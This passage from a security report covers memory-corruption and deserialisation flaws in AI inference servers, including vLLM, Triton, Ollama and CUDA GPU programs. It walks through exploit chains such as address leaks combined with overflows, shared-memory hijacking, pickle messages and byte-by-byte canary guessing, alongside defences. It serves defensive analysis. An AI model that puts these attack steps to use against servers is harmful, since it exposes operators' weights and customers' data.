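A successful attacker could run commands with the permissions of the process that decoded the video. According to vLLM's documentation, this is currently the API server process, which loads media on eight threads by default. The attacker would immediately have access to customers' prompts and replies, along with any passwords or keys the process can read, but the weights are in the memory of the separate GPU workers.

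The easiest way to get the weights is probably to read the file on disk, which the intruder can open if the API server and the workers share a user account. If the operator has blocked access to that file, the intruder could try to read a worker's memory through the operating system's debugging functions, or attack the kernel.

Red Hat sells products containing vLLM, and its assessment, *CVE-2026-22778*, warns of full compromise of the affected system. That seems right about the weights in a default installation. Many operators use vLLM to serve models that anyone can download, so they have more to fear from the theft of their customers' data than of the weights. A company that has trained its own model, or adapted a public one with private data, could have its weights stolen as well.

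### One repair that held and one that did not

In version 0.14.1, the developers added a filter that removes memory addresses from error messages, and they updated OpenCV to a release with a corrected decoder. Either change would have stopped this particular attack.

The decoder bug had been in the public catalogue for 146 days when the vLLM flaw was disclosed. Its entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), dates from 9 September 2025 and lists only FFmpeg versions before 8.0 as affected. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) shows that by late October the Linux distributor had fixed the bug in its 24.04 release but had decided not to fix it in three older ones because the change was too intrusive. Even a fully updated operating system would not have protected vLLM, because OpenCV came with its own copy of FFmpeg. Operators had to check that copy to find out whether their servers were vulnerable.

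The other repair, the filter, missed several routes. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, includes a chronology by the security researcher Kai Aizen. The developers introduced the filter on 9 January 2026. Six days later, they added an interface compatible with Anthropic's API that returned unfiltered error messages. They repeated the mistake in another of that interface's functions in March and in a speech-to-text service in May. Aizen found that sending an invalid image through the Anthropic-compatible interface still leaked the same kind of address.

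The filter failed because the developers had put it in a general handler for errors that no other code had dealt with. The new interfaces caught their own errors and wrote their own replies, so the messages never reached that handler. Aizen suggested filtering all outgoing error messages at a single point, and removing anything that looks like an address instead of matching one exact format. NVD's *CVE-2026-54236 Detail*, published in June, lists version 0.23.1rc0 as the first with the omissions corrected.

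For several months, a server with the updated decoder could still leak its memory layout. The known attack no longer worked because the overflow had been fixed. But anyone who found another overflow in the API server during that time could have used the leaked address to exploit it, and ASLR would again have provided about three bits of uncertainty.

### Other defences that might have worked

Hiding all error details from clients would have been safer than filtering them. A server can report only that an image is invalid and keep the full message in a private log. Attackers would then have had to search through billions of possible memory layouts again, and the server would have slowed down very little. This would not have stopped anyone from crashing the server with a malicious video, and it would have protected the server only until someone found a different leak.

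Isolating the decoder limits what an intruder gains by compromising it. Moving it to another process is not enough if that process can still open the weights file. The process must run under its own restricted account, with no stored credentials and no network access beyond a channel that receives media and returns pixels. The attack on vLLM would then have given the intruder control of a process containing little besides the media it was decoding. Starting a new process for each file would also protect other customers' media.

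Some of the software for a coarser separation already exists. vLLM's *Renderer APIs* describes a way to prepare requests, including processing media, on a machine without a GPU. The engine then receives only prepared input and returns tokens. vLLM's documentation presents this as a way to make deployment flexible, but it would also have kept the vulnerable decoder on a different machine from the weights, unless the operator also stored a copy of them on the decoder's machine. An intruder would have needed a second flaw to get beyond that machine. This separation would protect prompts much less, because the same front-end server turns customers' text into tokens and the model's tokens back into text.

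NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal*, a documentation page for its Dynamo serving system, includes an example in which a dedicated worker decodes video into frames. In another version of the page, the language-model worker processes the video, even though images go to a separate worker. An operator therefore cannot assume that a system with separate media workers keeps video decoders away from the weights.

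Refusing unnecessary formats would have been simpler than any of this. Customers rarely need to send a chatbot video made of JPEG 2000 frames. NVIDIA lists only H.264 and H.265, two common video formats, as supported in Dynamo, and Dynamo rejects all media unless the operator enables it when starting the server. A vLLM server that checked the format before decoding and accepted only those two would not have run the faulty code. vLLM also lets operators restrict the websites from which the server fetches media, and recommends doing so to defend against a different kind of attack. This restriction would have blocked a link to the attacker's own site, but not a malicious file on a permitted site or one included in the request itself.

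A memory-safe decoder would have prevented the overflow. Its bounds checks would have stopped the oversized write to the small buffer with an error, making the leaked address useless in this attack. The amount of code to rewrite would be a bigger obstacle than any loss of speed. FFmpeg supports many formats, and rewriting all its decoders would take years, but an inference server could use safe decoders for two or three formats and refuse the rest.

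How much finer randomisation would have helped depends on what it randomised. Shacham and colleagues estimated that reordering the functions inside the C library would add 10 to 12 bits of randomness, which would have raised the eight possibilities to between 8,192 and 32,768. With one restart a minute and a new layout each time, the search would have taken between six days and three weeks on average. Most operators would notice a server that crashed every minute for days, and a limit on crashes would be useful again.

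Randomising the distance between the heap and the C library would have been even more effective. ASLR moved the two nearly together, so the attacker could infer the library's position from the leaked heap address. If the system had chosen the two positions independently, the attacker would have had to search for the library from the beginning. The attacker would still have known where some of the program's data was, which might have been enough for a data-only attack.

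Among the systems that move code while a program runs, TASR fits this case well because it moves the code when input follows output. Here the output was the error message and the later input was the video, so the move would have come between the leak and the attack. But TASR slows programs considerably, and it has to find and update the program's code pointers at each move. Applying it to a Python server with dozens of precompiled libraries would be a major project, and there seems to be little reason for an operator to undertake it before hiding the error message and restricting the video formats.

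### A faulty write without a leak

An attack is much less certain when the attacker has only a memory-corruption bug, as with an earlier vLLM flaw, CVE-2025-62164. OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025) reproduces the November 2025 advisory. vLLM allowed customers to send prompt embeddings, the arrays of numbers, or tensors, into which a model converts text, instead of the text itself. A sparse tensor saves space by storing only nonzero values and their positions, and vLLM expanded it to full size after loading.

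PyTorch, the library that expanded the tensor, can check that every position lies inside the array. This check has been off by default since version 2.8.0, and vLLM did not turn it back on. A tensor with an invalid position could therefore make the server write outside the array. The developers reported that this could crash vLLM and "potentially" lead to code execution. They did not describe an address leak or a working exploit that took over a server.

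As the wording shows, this bug differs from the video flaw mostly in the evidence. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) classes it among bugs that may let an attacker choose both what to write and where. The advisory describes the position as relative to the start of the array, so an attacker might be able to alter nearby data without knowing any absolute address. Redirecting the program to a particular function would normally require an absolute address. ASLR is therefore a likely obstacle to code execution, but nobody has shown that ASLR is what prevented it.

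The two affected releases, 0.10.2 and 0.11.0, also contained the error-message leak that became public the following February. An attacker could therefore both corrupt memory and learn an address on a server that ran either release and accepted images and prompt embeddings, although neither advisory describes combining the two flaws. An operator who judged the November flaw on its own would have overestimated how much ASLR protected the server.

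This flaw also took more than one attempt to fix. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-56340*, the developers at first only turned prompt embeddings off by default, so servers whose operators turned them back on remained vulnerable until version 0.13.0. NVD's analysts scored the remaining flaw as able to stop the service but not to steal or alter data, which suggests that they did not consider code execution established.

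An enforced defence is unusually easy here because the necessary bounds check already existed and only had to be enabled. The check examines each position once, when the tensor arrives, so it adds work to a rarely used kind of request and not to the running of the model. vLLM now also limits how large a customer's tensor may become, and checks that size before expanding the tensor.

### Later flaws and evidence of attacks

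Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, had a memory error that ASLR does not prevent. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) reports on the flaw, CVE-2026-7482, which the security company Cyera named Bleeding Llama. A model file could declare more data than it contained. When Ollama converted the file, it read past the end of the buffer and copied whatever came next into the new model, which the attacker could then send to their own server. The copied data could include API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. According to the report, the flaw likely affected more than 300,000 servers. It is fixed in version 0.17.1 and later.

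The attacker did not need to locate anything, because the program supplied the starting address and read too far. Finer randomisation of the code would not have helped either. Randomising the order of objects on the heap could change which secrets lie beside the buffer, but an attacker who can repeat the request may get another sample. A bounds check would have prevented the flaw. The programming language normally provides one, but in this part of the code Ollama's developers had used a feature that bypasses it. A memory-safe decoder for vLLM would need scrutiny wherever it used a similar feature.

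OSV's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) describes a more recent memory error in vLLM, disclosed in August, that could give one customer part or all of another's result. The error was in a GPU program, where the layout of the CPU's memory is irrelevant.

Nobody has publicly confirmed a real attack using the video flaw. MITRE's *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026) includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which recorded no exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack. The assessment dates from 3 February, one day after the disclosure, and was unchanged in July. Orca Security knew of no confirmed attacks when the flaw became public, but expected attempts soon because the technical details were available. Few operators would recognise an invalid image followed by a crash as an attempted break-in, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence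 that nobody tried.

CISA has confirmed attacks on other AI software. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) covers a flaw in a gateway that forwards requests to many models. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* covers one in a system that spreads machine-learning work over several computers. Both flaws let attackers run commands without corrupting memory or knowing any addresses in it.

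## Triton and copied message code: attacks that need no memory address

In 2025, security researchers disclosed two attacks on inference servers that depend little or not at all on the memory layout. In NVIDIA's Triton, the attacker needed the name of an internal memory region, which an error message revealed. The other attack exploited ShadowMQ, a flaw in code that several servers use to pass messages between their own processes, and the attacker only had to send such a server a message.

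### A leaked name in Triton

Triton runs models through components called backends. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, a report by the cloud-security company Wiz, concerns the Python backend, which some other backends also use. The Python backend's C++ part receives requests, and a separate process loads and runs the model. The two exchange data through shared memory, a region that both can open by name.

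The attacker first sends a very large request. The backend cannot enlarge the region enough to hold it and returns an error message containing the region's full name. This resembles the vLLM address leak, except that it reveals a name instead of an address.

The attacker then passes that name to a public feature of Triton. The feature lets a client register a shared-memory region where Triton reads inputs and writes results, which avoids sending large arrays over the network. Triton did not check whether the region belonged to a client or to Triton itself. After registering the internal region, the attacker could use ordinary inference requests to read and change the backend's private data.

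Wiz describes two ways to get from there to control of the server but withholds the details. The attacker could corrupt pointers in the region so that the backend accesses memory outside it, or forge the messages that the two processes exchange.

ASLR does not affect the first two steps, because the operating system finds the region by name wherever it is in memory. The attacker's reads and writes use offsets from the start of the region, so moving the whole region hides nothing inside it. ASLR could still obstruct an attacker trying to aim a corrupted pointer at something outside the region, since that takes an address. But the attacker can already read the region, and some structures there contain pointers that may reveal one. Forged messages might not require an address.

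The region's name was random. The example Wiz published ends in what looks like a version 4 UUID, a standard identifier with 122 random bits, compared with 28 for the memory layout of an ordinary program. Nobody could have guessed the name, but the error message revealed it in full. An ownership check would have protected the region even after the leak.

Wiz's *CVE-2025-23319* rates the severity of the chain's out-of-bounds write at 8.1 out of 10. *CVE-2025-23320* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the leak at 7.5. The third flaw, CVE-2025-23334, is an out-of-bounds read. NVIDIA fixed all three in version 25.07, released on 4 August 2025, 81 days after Wiz reported them.

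The Python backend's shared memory soon needed another fix. Wiz's *CVE-2025-23329* describes a flaw, disclosed on 17 September, that let an attacker identify, access and corrupt this memory. Triton 25.08 fixed the flaw. The flaw's published rating covers only loss of service.

An intruder who completed the chain could probably reach the weights more easily than one who took over vLLM's API server, because the Python backend runs the model itself. The intruder might also have root access, which gives full administrator rights on a Linux system. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) describes what may be the same leak, found for a hacking contest, and reports that an attacker could combine it with other flaws to run code as root. Giving the weights file to a different user account would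 not stop an intruder with root access.

Wiz did not report any real attacks. Particle.news' *NVIDIA Releases Triton Server Version 25.07 to Patch Critical Python-Backend Flaws*, a news aggregator's summary from August 2025, said there was no evidence of exploitation. Neither source covers what happened later.

### Messages that contain code

*ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes a series of flaws that Oligo Security found in inference software. The affected programs passed messages using ZeroMQ, a networking library. Its Python version has a function that receives bytes and rebuilds a Python object from them with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects.

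Deserialisation means rebuilding an object from stored or transmitted bytes. With pickle, it is unsafe if a stranger can supply the bytes. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) explains that pickled data is a sequence of instructions that can run arbitrary code while Python loads it.

An attacker connects to a vulnerable server's ZeroMQ socket and sends a pickled message, which the server loads without checking who sent it. The message contains the name of a function, and Python looks up the name and calls the function wherever it is in memory. The attacker therefore does not have to overwrite anything or find an address, and the same message still works if the server restarts with a new layout.

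Finer software diversity does not help, because it preserves the program's behaviour, which includes loading pickled messages. Bounds checks and control-flow integrity would not help either, because Python is calling a valid function in the normal way. A randomised defence would have to rename functions on each installation and update every library and saved file that uses them, which is much harder than replacing pickle.

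| Product | Flaw and severity | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050, scored 6.3 and 9.3 | October 2024: replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165, "critical" according to Lumelsky | May 2025: made a newer, safe engine the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254, 9.3 | May 2025: added a check that the sender holds a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025: replaced pickle with msgpack |
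| SGLang | No CVE number | Incomplete in November 2025 |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | No CVE number | None by November 2025 |

The two scores for Meta's flaw come from The Hacker News (2025). The repairs differ in strength. JSON and msgpack are data formats, so a message in either contains no instruction to run a function. NVIDIA's check rejects messages from senders without the key, but an intruder who steals the key from one machine in a cluster could presumably still send harmful messages to the others.

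An attacker has to reach the socket, which operators can prevent by keeping it on a private network. But Lumelsky found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets exposed to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers, though he did not say how many ran vulnerable code. Oligo demonstrated the attack on TensorRT-LLM and Modular Max but reported no real attacks through these flaws.

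Removing pickle from model files is harder than removing it from messages, because so many published models use it. According to *PickleFuzzer*, monthly downloads from pickle-based model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. *PickleBall* (2025) presents a tool for loading such files more safely. In its tests, the tool blocked all known attacks in malicious models and still loaded most of the harmless ones. A company that serves only its own weights can save them in a safer format.

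### Different products with the same flaw

Inference servers from different developers may share code, and therefore flaws, as ShadowMQ shows. According to a comment at the top of SGLang's vulnerable file, the file was adapted from vLLM, and Modular borrowed code from both. An operator who ran all three to avoid a monoculture could have had the same flaw in every one.

Lumelsky attributes the whole pattern to code reuse, but his evidence is weaker for Meta and NVIDIA. Their code used pickle in nearly the same unsafe way, but he does not point to a copied file. Their developers may have independently chosen the same convenient function, which would be just as bad for an operator as copying.

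Meta fixed the shared flaw about seven months before vLLM and NVIDIA did, and SGLang still had not finished fixing it a year later. During that time, anyone who read about Meta's flaw could look for it in the other projects.

Whether a second product helps depends on what the attacker needs. The table below compares three arrangements using illustrative figures. Each product has a 10% chance in a given year of containing a flaw that an attacker can use. In the third arrangement, the products share code that has a 5% chance of containing such a flaw, and each product's own code accounts for the rest of its 10%.

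| Arrangement | Attacker can break at least one server | Attacker can break both |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers running the same product | 10% | 10% |
| Two independent products | 19% | 1% |
| Two products with shared code | 15% | 5% |

As with diversified replicas, a thief needs to break only one server that holds the weights, so using two independent products almost doubles the risk of theft. A second product reduces that risk only if the attacker has to defeat both, as in N-variant execution. Shared code removes much of that benefit because it makes a joint failure about five times as likely as with independent products.

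Products may also share an entire engine. In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, the security company Cyera reports ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, which it says powers most deployments of models on people's own machines. *LIMA* (Sen, Longoria and Liu, 2026) describes Ollama and LocalAI as management layers that pass requests to an underlying engine such as llama.cpp. An operator who chooses two products should check that they don't both run on it.

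### What independence would require

Avoiding copied files would not be enough to prevent shared flaws. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, examined 251 public vulnerabilities in 18 AI software projects and found similar flaws in code that performed similar tasks. For example, unsafe deserialisation of model files accounted for nine vulnerabilities across five projects.

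In one case, two training tools let users specify where a model add-on was located, and both loaded the add-on unsafely. One tool called the loading function directly, while the other started a separate command that eventually called it. A search for copied code could easily miss that the two tools shared a flaw. Dong and colleagues built an AI-assisted tool that looks for variants of known flaws, and it found more than 20 new vulnerabilities. Developers had acknowledged 11 of them by publication.

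Using different programming languages helps more than Sen and colleagues suggest. They found that the same fields in a malicious model file could cause a heap overflow in C or C++ and a crash in Go, a memory-safe language. They conclude, correctly, that the choice of language does not eliminate the underlying flaw, but a crash endangers the weights much less than an overflow that might let an attacker take over the server.

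To make two servers independent, separate teams would have to write them from a description of what the server should do, without looking at each other's code. They would also need to use different libraries and message formats, and preferably different programming languages. The servers would still share a GPU driver and firmware unless they used different makes of GPU. The teams could also make the same mistake, so the operator would have to test each server for the known flaws of the other.

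The amount of work depends mainly on how much of the supporting software the teams replace. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, count 146,000 lines of code in vLLM, 2.4 million in PyTorch and 615,000 in Transformers, a library of model designs. If we assume a programmer completes 10,000 lines a year, rewriting vLLM alone would take about 15 programmer-years and rewriting all three about 316. A server for one model would need only a fraction of this code. But vLLM imports 244 compiled libraries, and its developers made about 7,500 changes in a year. The second team would have to implement any of these changes that its operator wanted.

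Shi and colleagues propose a less demanding approach that treats the serving software as untrusted. Their system, GIFT, runs a 5,600-line Rust monitor in its own virtual machine and gives it sole control of the GPUs. The serving software schedules requests but handles only encrypted prompts and replies. The monitor decrypts the prompts, runs only approved GPU programs and blocks operations that would mix different users' data.

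GIFT's designers built it partly in response to an attack they had demonstrated on vLLM. They used a known code-execution flaw to replace a function that tracks the prompt cache. The replacement gave the GPU the wrong user's data, so a test user called Bob received a reply addressed to Alice, even though the GPU program itself ran normally.

GIFT reduced the number of requests a server could handle by at most 5%, or by up to 10.7% in a version that uses confidential computing. It is designed to protect users' data, but it should also make the weights harder to steal, because the monitor loads them and the serving software has no direct access to the GPU. The operator would still have to keep the weights file away from the serving software. The monitor's 5,600 lines of code are far easier to check than three million, but a serious flaw in them could undo all this protection.

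### How many flaws are memory errors

Three surveys give some idea of how often randomising the memory layout could help. They cover different kinds of software and count flaws differently, so adding their figures together would be wrong.

| Survey | Memory errors | Unsafe deserialisation | Other common types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: 529 flaws in 77 language-model projects | About 15 (3%) | At least 30 (6%) | Path traversal 121, injection 91, access control 76 |
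| Shifat and colleagues: 295 advisories | No type in the ten most common | 22 | Command injection 41, code injection 24, path traversal 18 |
| Sen and colleagues: 60 flaws in four inference programs | Included in the 42% that involve model files | About 11% | Path traversal, also included in the 42% |

Path traversal lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder, and injection makes a program treat input as commands or code. Neither attack normally requires knowing a memory address.

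*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected reports published since late 2022, and two researchers classified each by hand. The memory total here counts nine flaws in which programs read or wrote outside a buffer and six errors in reading model files. At least one of the six is known only to cause a crash. The deserialisation total is a minimum because the survey puts some other cases in a mixed category.

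The survey's main weakness for judging inference servers is that only 21 of its 529 flaws were in model-serving software, while 210 were in applications and user interfaces. About two-thirds of the reports came from huntr, a site that pays people for finding bugs, so the totals partly reflect what those people chose to look for.

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub's security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms related to language models. Their figures count labels, so an advisory with several labels is counted more than once. The search also caught 35 advisories about packages unrelated to language models. Most of the advisories concerned Python and JavaScript packages, so the survey probably undercounts memory errors in C and C++ programs.

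The survey by Sen and colleagues is the most relevant to inference. They searched the US vulnerability database for llama.cpp, vLLM, Ollama and LocalAI, checked each result by hand and reproduced 58 of the 60 flaws. They grouped flaws partly by how the attack is delivered, so their 42% figure for malicious model files covers path traversal as well as heap overflows and doesn't measure memory corruption alone. They left out Triton because they studied software that people run on their own machines.

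The categories also overlap, so the label "deserialisation" is not enough to show whether randomisation would help. Shifat and colleagues use vLLM's prompt-embedding flaw, CVE-2025-62164, as an example of unsafe deserialisation, but OSV also lists it as an out-of-bounds write. ASLR might obstruct an attack that uses that write, but would do nothing against a pickled message.

Public reports do not measure how many flaws remain undiscovered or how useful each would be to a skilled attacker. Even the count of known flaws depends on how one searches for them. Shi and colleagues count seven for Triton, while TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers* reports that version 25.07 alone fixed 17.

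The broad surveys still suggest that memory errors are probably a small minority of reported flaws in AI software as a whole, but their share may well be higher in inference engines written in C and C++. An operator may face both memory errors and other flaws in one product. Action1's *CVE-2026-24214* lists six Triton flaws that NVIDIA fixed in 2026, one of them rated 9.8. They included ways around authentication and file restrictions as well as out-of-bounds reads and integer overflows.

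## Memory errors in GPU programs and the limits of CUDA's randomisation

Most of the attacks so far start in code that runs on the CPU, but GPU programs can contain memory errors too, because developers mostly write them in dialects of C++ that lack bounds checks. These programs work directly on the weights, and some process arrays whose size a customer controls. An attacker who exploited an error in one would already be in the part of the server that holds the model. CUDA has its own versions of ASLR and stack canaries for GPU programs, but researchers have found both weaker than the CPU versions.

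### Memory spaces and missing protections

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, most of them doing the same calculation on different data. CUDA gives these threads several kinds of memory.

| Memory space | Typical contents | Intended access |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Weights, inputs, prompt cache, program code | Every GPU program in the process |
| Local | A thread's stack, where functions keep their variables | One thread |
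| Shared | Working data that threads use often | Threads in the same group |
| Constant | Fixed values, including the stack canary | Every thread, for reading only |

Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, found that overflows can cross the boundaries between some of the GPU's memory spaces. The GPU keeps local memory on the same chips as global memory, and each location in local memory has two addresses. One works only for the thread that owns the data, and the other is a global address that any thread can use. A write past the end of an array in global memory can therefore change another thread's stack, including the return address, where execution continues after a function finishes. An overflow that starts in local memory usually stays there because the compiler generally uses short addresses that cannot reach the other spaces.

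GPUs also lack two standard CPU protections. They let programs execute data as code and overwrite existing code. An attacker who can redirect a GPU program's execution can therefore inject new code instead of having to reuse code that is already there. Guo and colleagues confirmed this on five NVIDIA GPUs, from the Volta generation of 2017 to the RTX 4090.

A driver update could stop attackers from overwriting code on existing GPUs. The tables that the GPU uses to translate addresses already include a setting that makes a page of memory read-only. NVIDIA's driver left it off even for code, but it worked when Guo and colleagues switched it on. The tables have no setting to prevent the GPU from executing data, and adding one would probably require new hardware.

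### Corrupting a model with a request

In their main experiment, Guo and colleagues attacked image-recognition models on an A100, a data-centre GPU, inside a virtual machine. The attacker was a remote customer who could send images and knew how the weights were laid out in memory. The researchers knew of no exploitable overflow in PyTorch or similar software, so they added one to a function that multiplies a matrix by a vector. The function copied part of the input into a fixed-size array on the stack without checking that it would fit, so an oversized input overwrote the return address.

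This overflow allowed attacks that injected code and attacks that reused code from NVIDIA's driver library, part of which CUDA loads into GPU memory for every program. Each attack changed weights in the model's first layer.

| Model | Original accuracy | Injected code, 10% of weights changed | Reused code, 10% changed | Reused code, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.4% | 10.0% | 87.1% | 10.8% |
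| VGG-19 | 83.6% | 13.5% | 74.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.0% | 58.2% | 84.9% | 65.3% |
| Vision Transformer | 93.6% | 0.1% | 92.8% | 88.5% |

Random guessing would score 10% for the first two models, which have ten output categories, and 0.1% for the others, which have a thousand. Injected code did so much damage because the attacker could write very large values. With code reuse, the attacker could choose only where to write, and the available code happened to write a small number, close to an ordinary weight. The results were similar for three small language models. Injected code lowered their accuracy to the level of random guessing, while code reuse lowered that of the largest, Flan-T5-Large, only from 42% to 35%, even when it changed every weight in the range.

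The damage lasts beyond the malicious request, because every later customer gets answers from the corrupted model until the worker reloads it.

This experiment measured only sabotage. Code running inside the worker's GPU program could also read the weights, but the attacker would still have to get them out of the machine. Hiding them in replies would be very slow. A token from a vocabulary of about 130,000 carries roughly two bytes, so the 50 gigabytes on one GPU would take about 25 billion tokens. An attacker could plausibly extract some of other customers' prompts this way, because they are much smaller. To steal a large model, the attacker would do better to take over the worker's CPU code, which can open the weights file and may have a network connection.

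ASLR did not hinder these attacks. The virtual machine used vGPU, NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU among virtual machines, and addresses stayed the same from run to run even though CUDA's ASLR was switched on. An attacker could find the useful addresses on one GPU and use them on every other GPU of the same generation with the same CUDA version. Guo and colleagues describe vGPU as a common way to run such models in the cloud. Their finding does not cover virtual machines that have a whole GPU to themselves without vGPU, so operators with that arrangement would need to test whether addresses change between runs.

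### A layout that moves as one block

Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert (2025), in *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda*, studied GPUs on which ASLR does work. They used a Quadro T400, a small workstation card, and modelled an inference server that receives input, runs a GPU program on it and returns the output. They assumed that the GPU program contained a memory error and that the CPU code had none. Current GPUs can execute injected data, but the study assumed that this was blocked, so the attacker had to rely on code reuse.

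Guo and colleagues found 52 reusable code fragments in NVIDIA's library, too few for arbitrary computation. Roels and colleagues later found 278, plus others that work only in combination with one of the 278. Together, the two kinds were enough to carry out any computation. PyTorch's own libraries contained thousands more fragments of the second kind.

Researchers found that CUDA's ASLR randomises up to 20 bits of some addresses, compared with the 28 bits that Song and colleagues count for ordinary CPU programs. The layout changes only when the process restarts. But the main weakness of CUDA's ASLR is that it moves all the code by the same distance.

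ASLR moves two functions at addresses A and B to A + r and B + r, where r is the random shift, so the distance between them is still B − A. GPU programs often store a jump as a distance from the current position instead of as a full address. An attacker who can overwrite such a distance needs only B − A, which is the same on every machine with the same software. Adding more bits to r would not help the defender. Roels and colleagues conclude that ASLR is "a mere nuisance" to such an attacker.

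The attack still needed one byte of address information, which varies between driver versions and CUDA installations. A flaw that disclosed some GPU code or constant memory would reveal this byte. It has only 256 possible values, so an attacker might also be able to guess it if the server kept running after a wrong guess.

Finer diversity, such as reordering the functions inside NVIDIA's library, would be more useful here than extra entropy because it would change these distances. New versions of the library already have a similar effect by accident, since they change the available fragments and the attacker has to know which version the server uses. NVIDIA would probably have to add deliberate variation itself, because it distributes much of this code only in compiled form. But developers can also distribute GPU programs in an intermediate language that CUDA translates on the customer's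 machine, and that translation would be a natural place to randomise the code.

### Canaries that survive a wrong guess

NVIDIA's compiler has an option that adds stack canaries to GPU programs. Each canary consists of seven random bytes and one zero byte. Before a function returns, it compares the canary on its stack with the original and stops the GPU program if they differ.

When the GPU program is stopped, the CPU process that started it keeps running and can start another GPU program with the same canary. An attacker whose overflow can change one byte at a time can therefore guess the canary byte by byte, as in the blind attacks on web servers. The search takes at most 7 × 256 = 1,792 tries, or about 900 on average. At one request a second, it would finish within half an hour.

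Roels and colleagues recommend a new canary for every GPU program the server starts. They expect this to add negligible overhead because starting a GPU program is already slow. An operator can get much the same benefit today by treating every GPU error as fatal and restarting the worker. The attacker would then have to guess all seven bytes of the canary at once, from about 72 quadrillion possibilities. Restarting also re-randomises the memory layout. Assuming a restart takes a minute, guessing 20 bits would take about two years on average, compared with about six days for an attacker making one guess a second without restarts. However, restarting does not stop an attack that uses only relative distances, because it requires no guessing.

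The compiler also omits the canary from any function that has no array larger than 40 bytes. Roels and colleagues used such a function to take control of a GPU program. They suggest omitting canaries only where the compiler can prove that every memory access is safe.

### Where the studies disagree

The two studies contradict each other on whether CUDA randomises the address of NVIDIA's driver library, the code that attackers most want to reuse. Guo and colleagues report that CUDA randomises the addresses of data and code when it runs outside vGPU, but always loads the driver library at a fixed address. Roels and colleagues report that CUDA randomises the addresses of all code pages, including those of the driver library, and they note the contradiction but do not explain it.

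Guo and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA had not adopted canaries on its GPUs, whereas Roels and colleagues tested NVIDIA's implementation of them.

Both differences may be due to changes NVIDIA made between the software versions tested. Guo and colleagues tested drivers up to version 550.67, from March 2024, and CUDA up to 12.4, while Roels and colleagues used driver 560.35.05 and CUDA 12.6. An operator can restart a test program several times to check whether its code addresses change.

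If the library stays in one place, an attacker can use its absolute addresses. If it moves together with the rest of the code, the distances between them stay the same, and knowing those may be enough for an attack. Moving them together therefore hinders only attacks that need an absolute address and have no leak to supply one.

### From the GPU into the CPU's memory

Both studies confined the attacker to the GPU. *GHost in the Shell*, by Roh, Choi and colleagues, showed how an attacker can get from there to the CPU side of the process. Their attack, GHOST-ATTACK, uses heterogeneous memory management (HMM), a Linux feature that lets GPU programs use ordinary CPU memory directly, so programmers don't have to copy data back and forth. NVIDIA's open-source driver has enabled HMM by default since version 535, in combination with CUDA 12.2 and a recent Linux kernel, so programs that never use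 HMM are exposed too.

Heterogeneous Memory Management (HMM) gives a GPU program the same access to the process's memory as the CPU code has. An attacker who controls the GPU program can find a useful target there despite ordinary CPU ASLR, because NVIDIA's CUDA library maps a region for communicating with the GPU at the same address every time. The attacker can follow data in that region to a record of where the program's code, heap, stack and libraries are. This requires no guessing, so the CPU's 28 bits of entropy give no protection.

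Roh and colleagues tested this on an RTX 4060, a consumer GPU, with driver version 570 and CUDA 12.8. In one test, they added an overflow to a GPU function in PyTorch and used a malicious input to take over the GPU program. The program then overwrote a code pointer in CPU memory and made the process run a command they chose. In another test, they placed a malicious GPU program inside Chrome, whose sandbox still allowed it to send arbitrary commands to the GPU driver. Chrome doesn't let websites run CUDA code, so this test assumed that future browsers would.

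The attack in the PyTorch test is more worrying for model weights because it gives the attacker control over the worker's CPU code, which Guo and colleagues' attack did not. That control makes stealing the weights more practical. vLLM's separation of the API server from the workers would not help, because the attack starts in the worker.

Moving the fixed region to a random address would remove the easiest way to find the layout, but Roh and colleagues argue that this would not be enough, because programs that use HMM routinely pass CPU addresses to the GPU and any one of these could leak the layout. The argument is weaker for a server that copies its data explicitly, as vLLM does for its inputs, since it would pass fewer such addresses. Such a server also has little need for HMM. Turning HMM off would close this route into CPU memory, and an operator could check in testing whether anything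 depends on HMM.

### How likely such attacks are

All three studies depended on a flaw that the researchers had planted or assumed, or on malicious code they had installed. None found an exploitable memory error in a real inference server's GPU programs. The studies also tested a limited range of GPUs. The A100 is a data-centre GPU, but the Quadro T400 and RTX 4060 are not, and none of the studies reports tests on the newer Hopper or Blackwell GPUs that many operators use.

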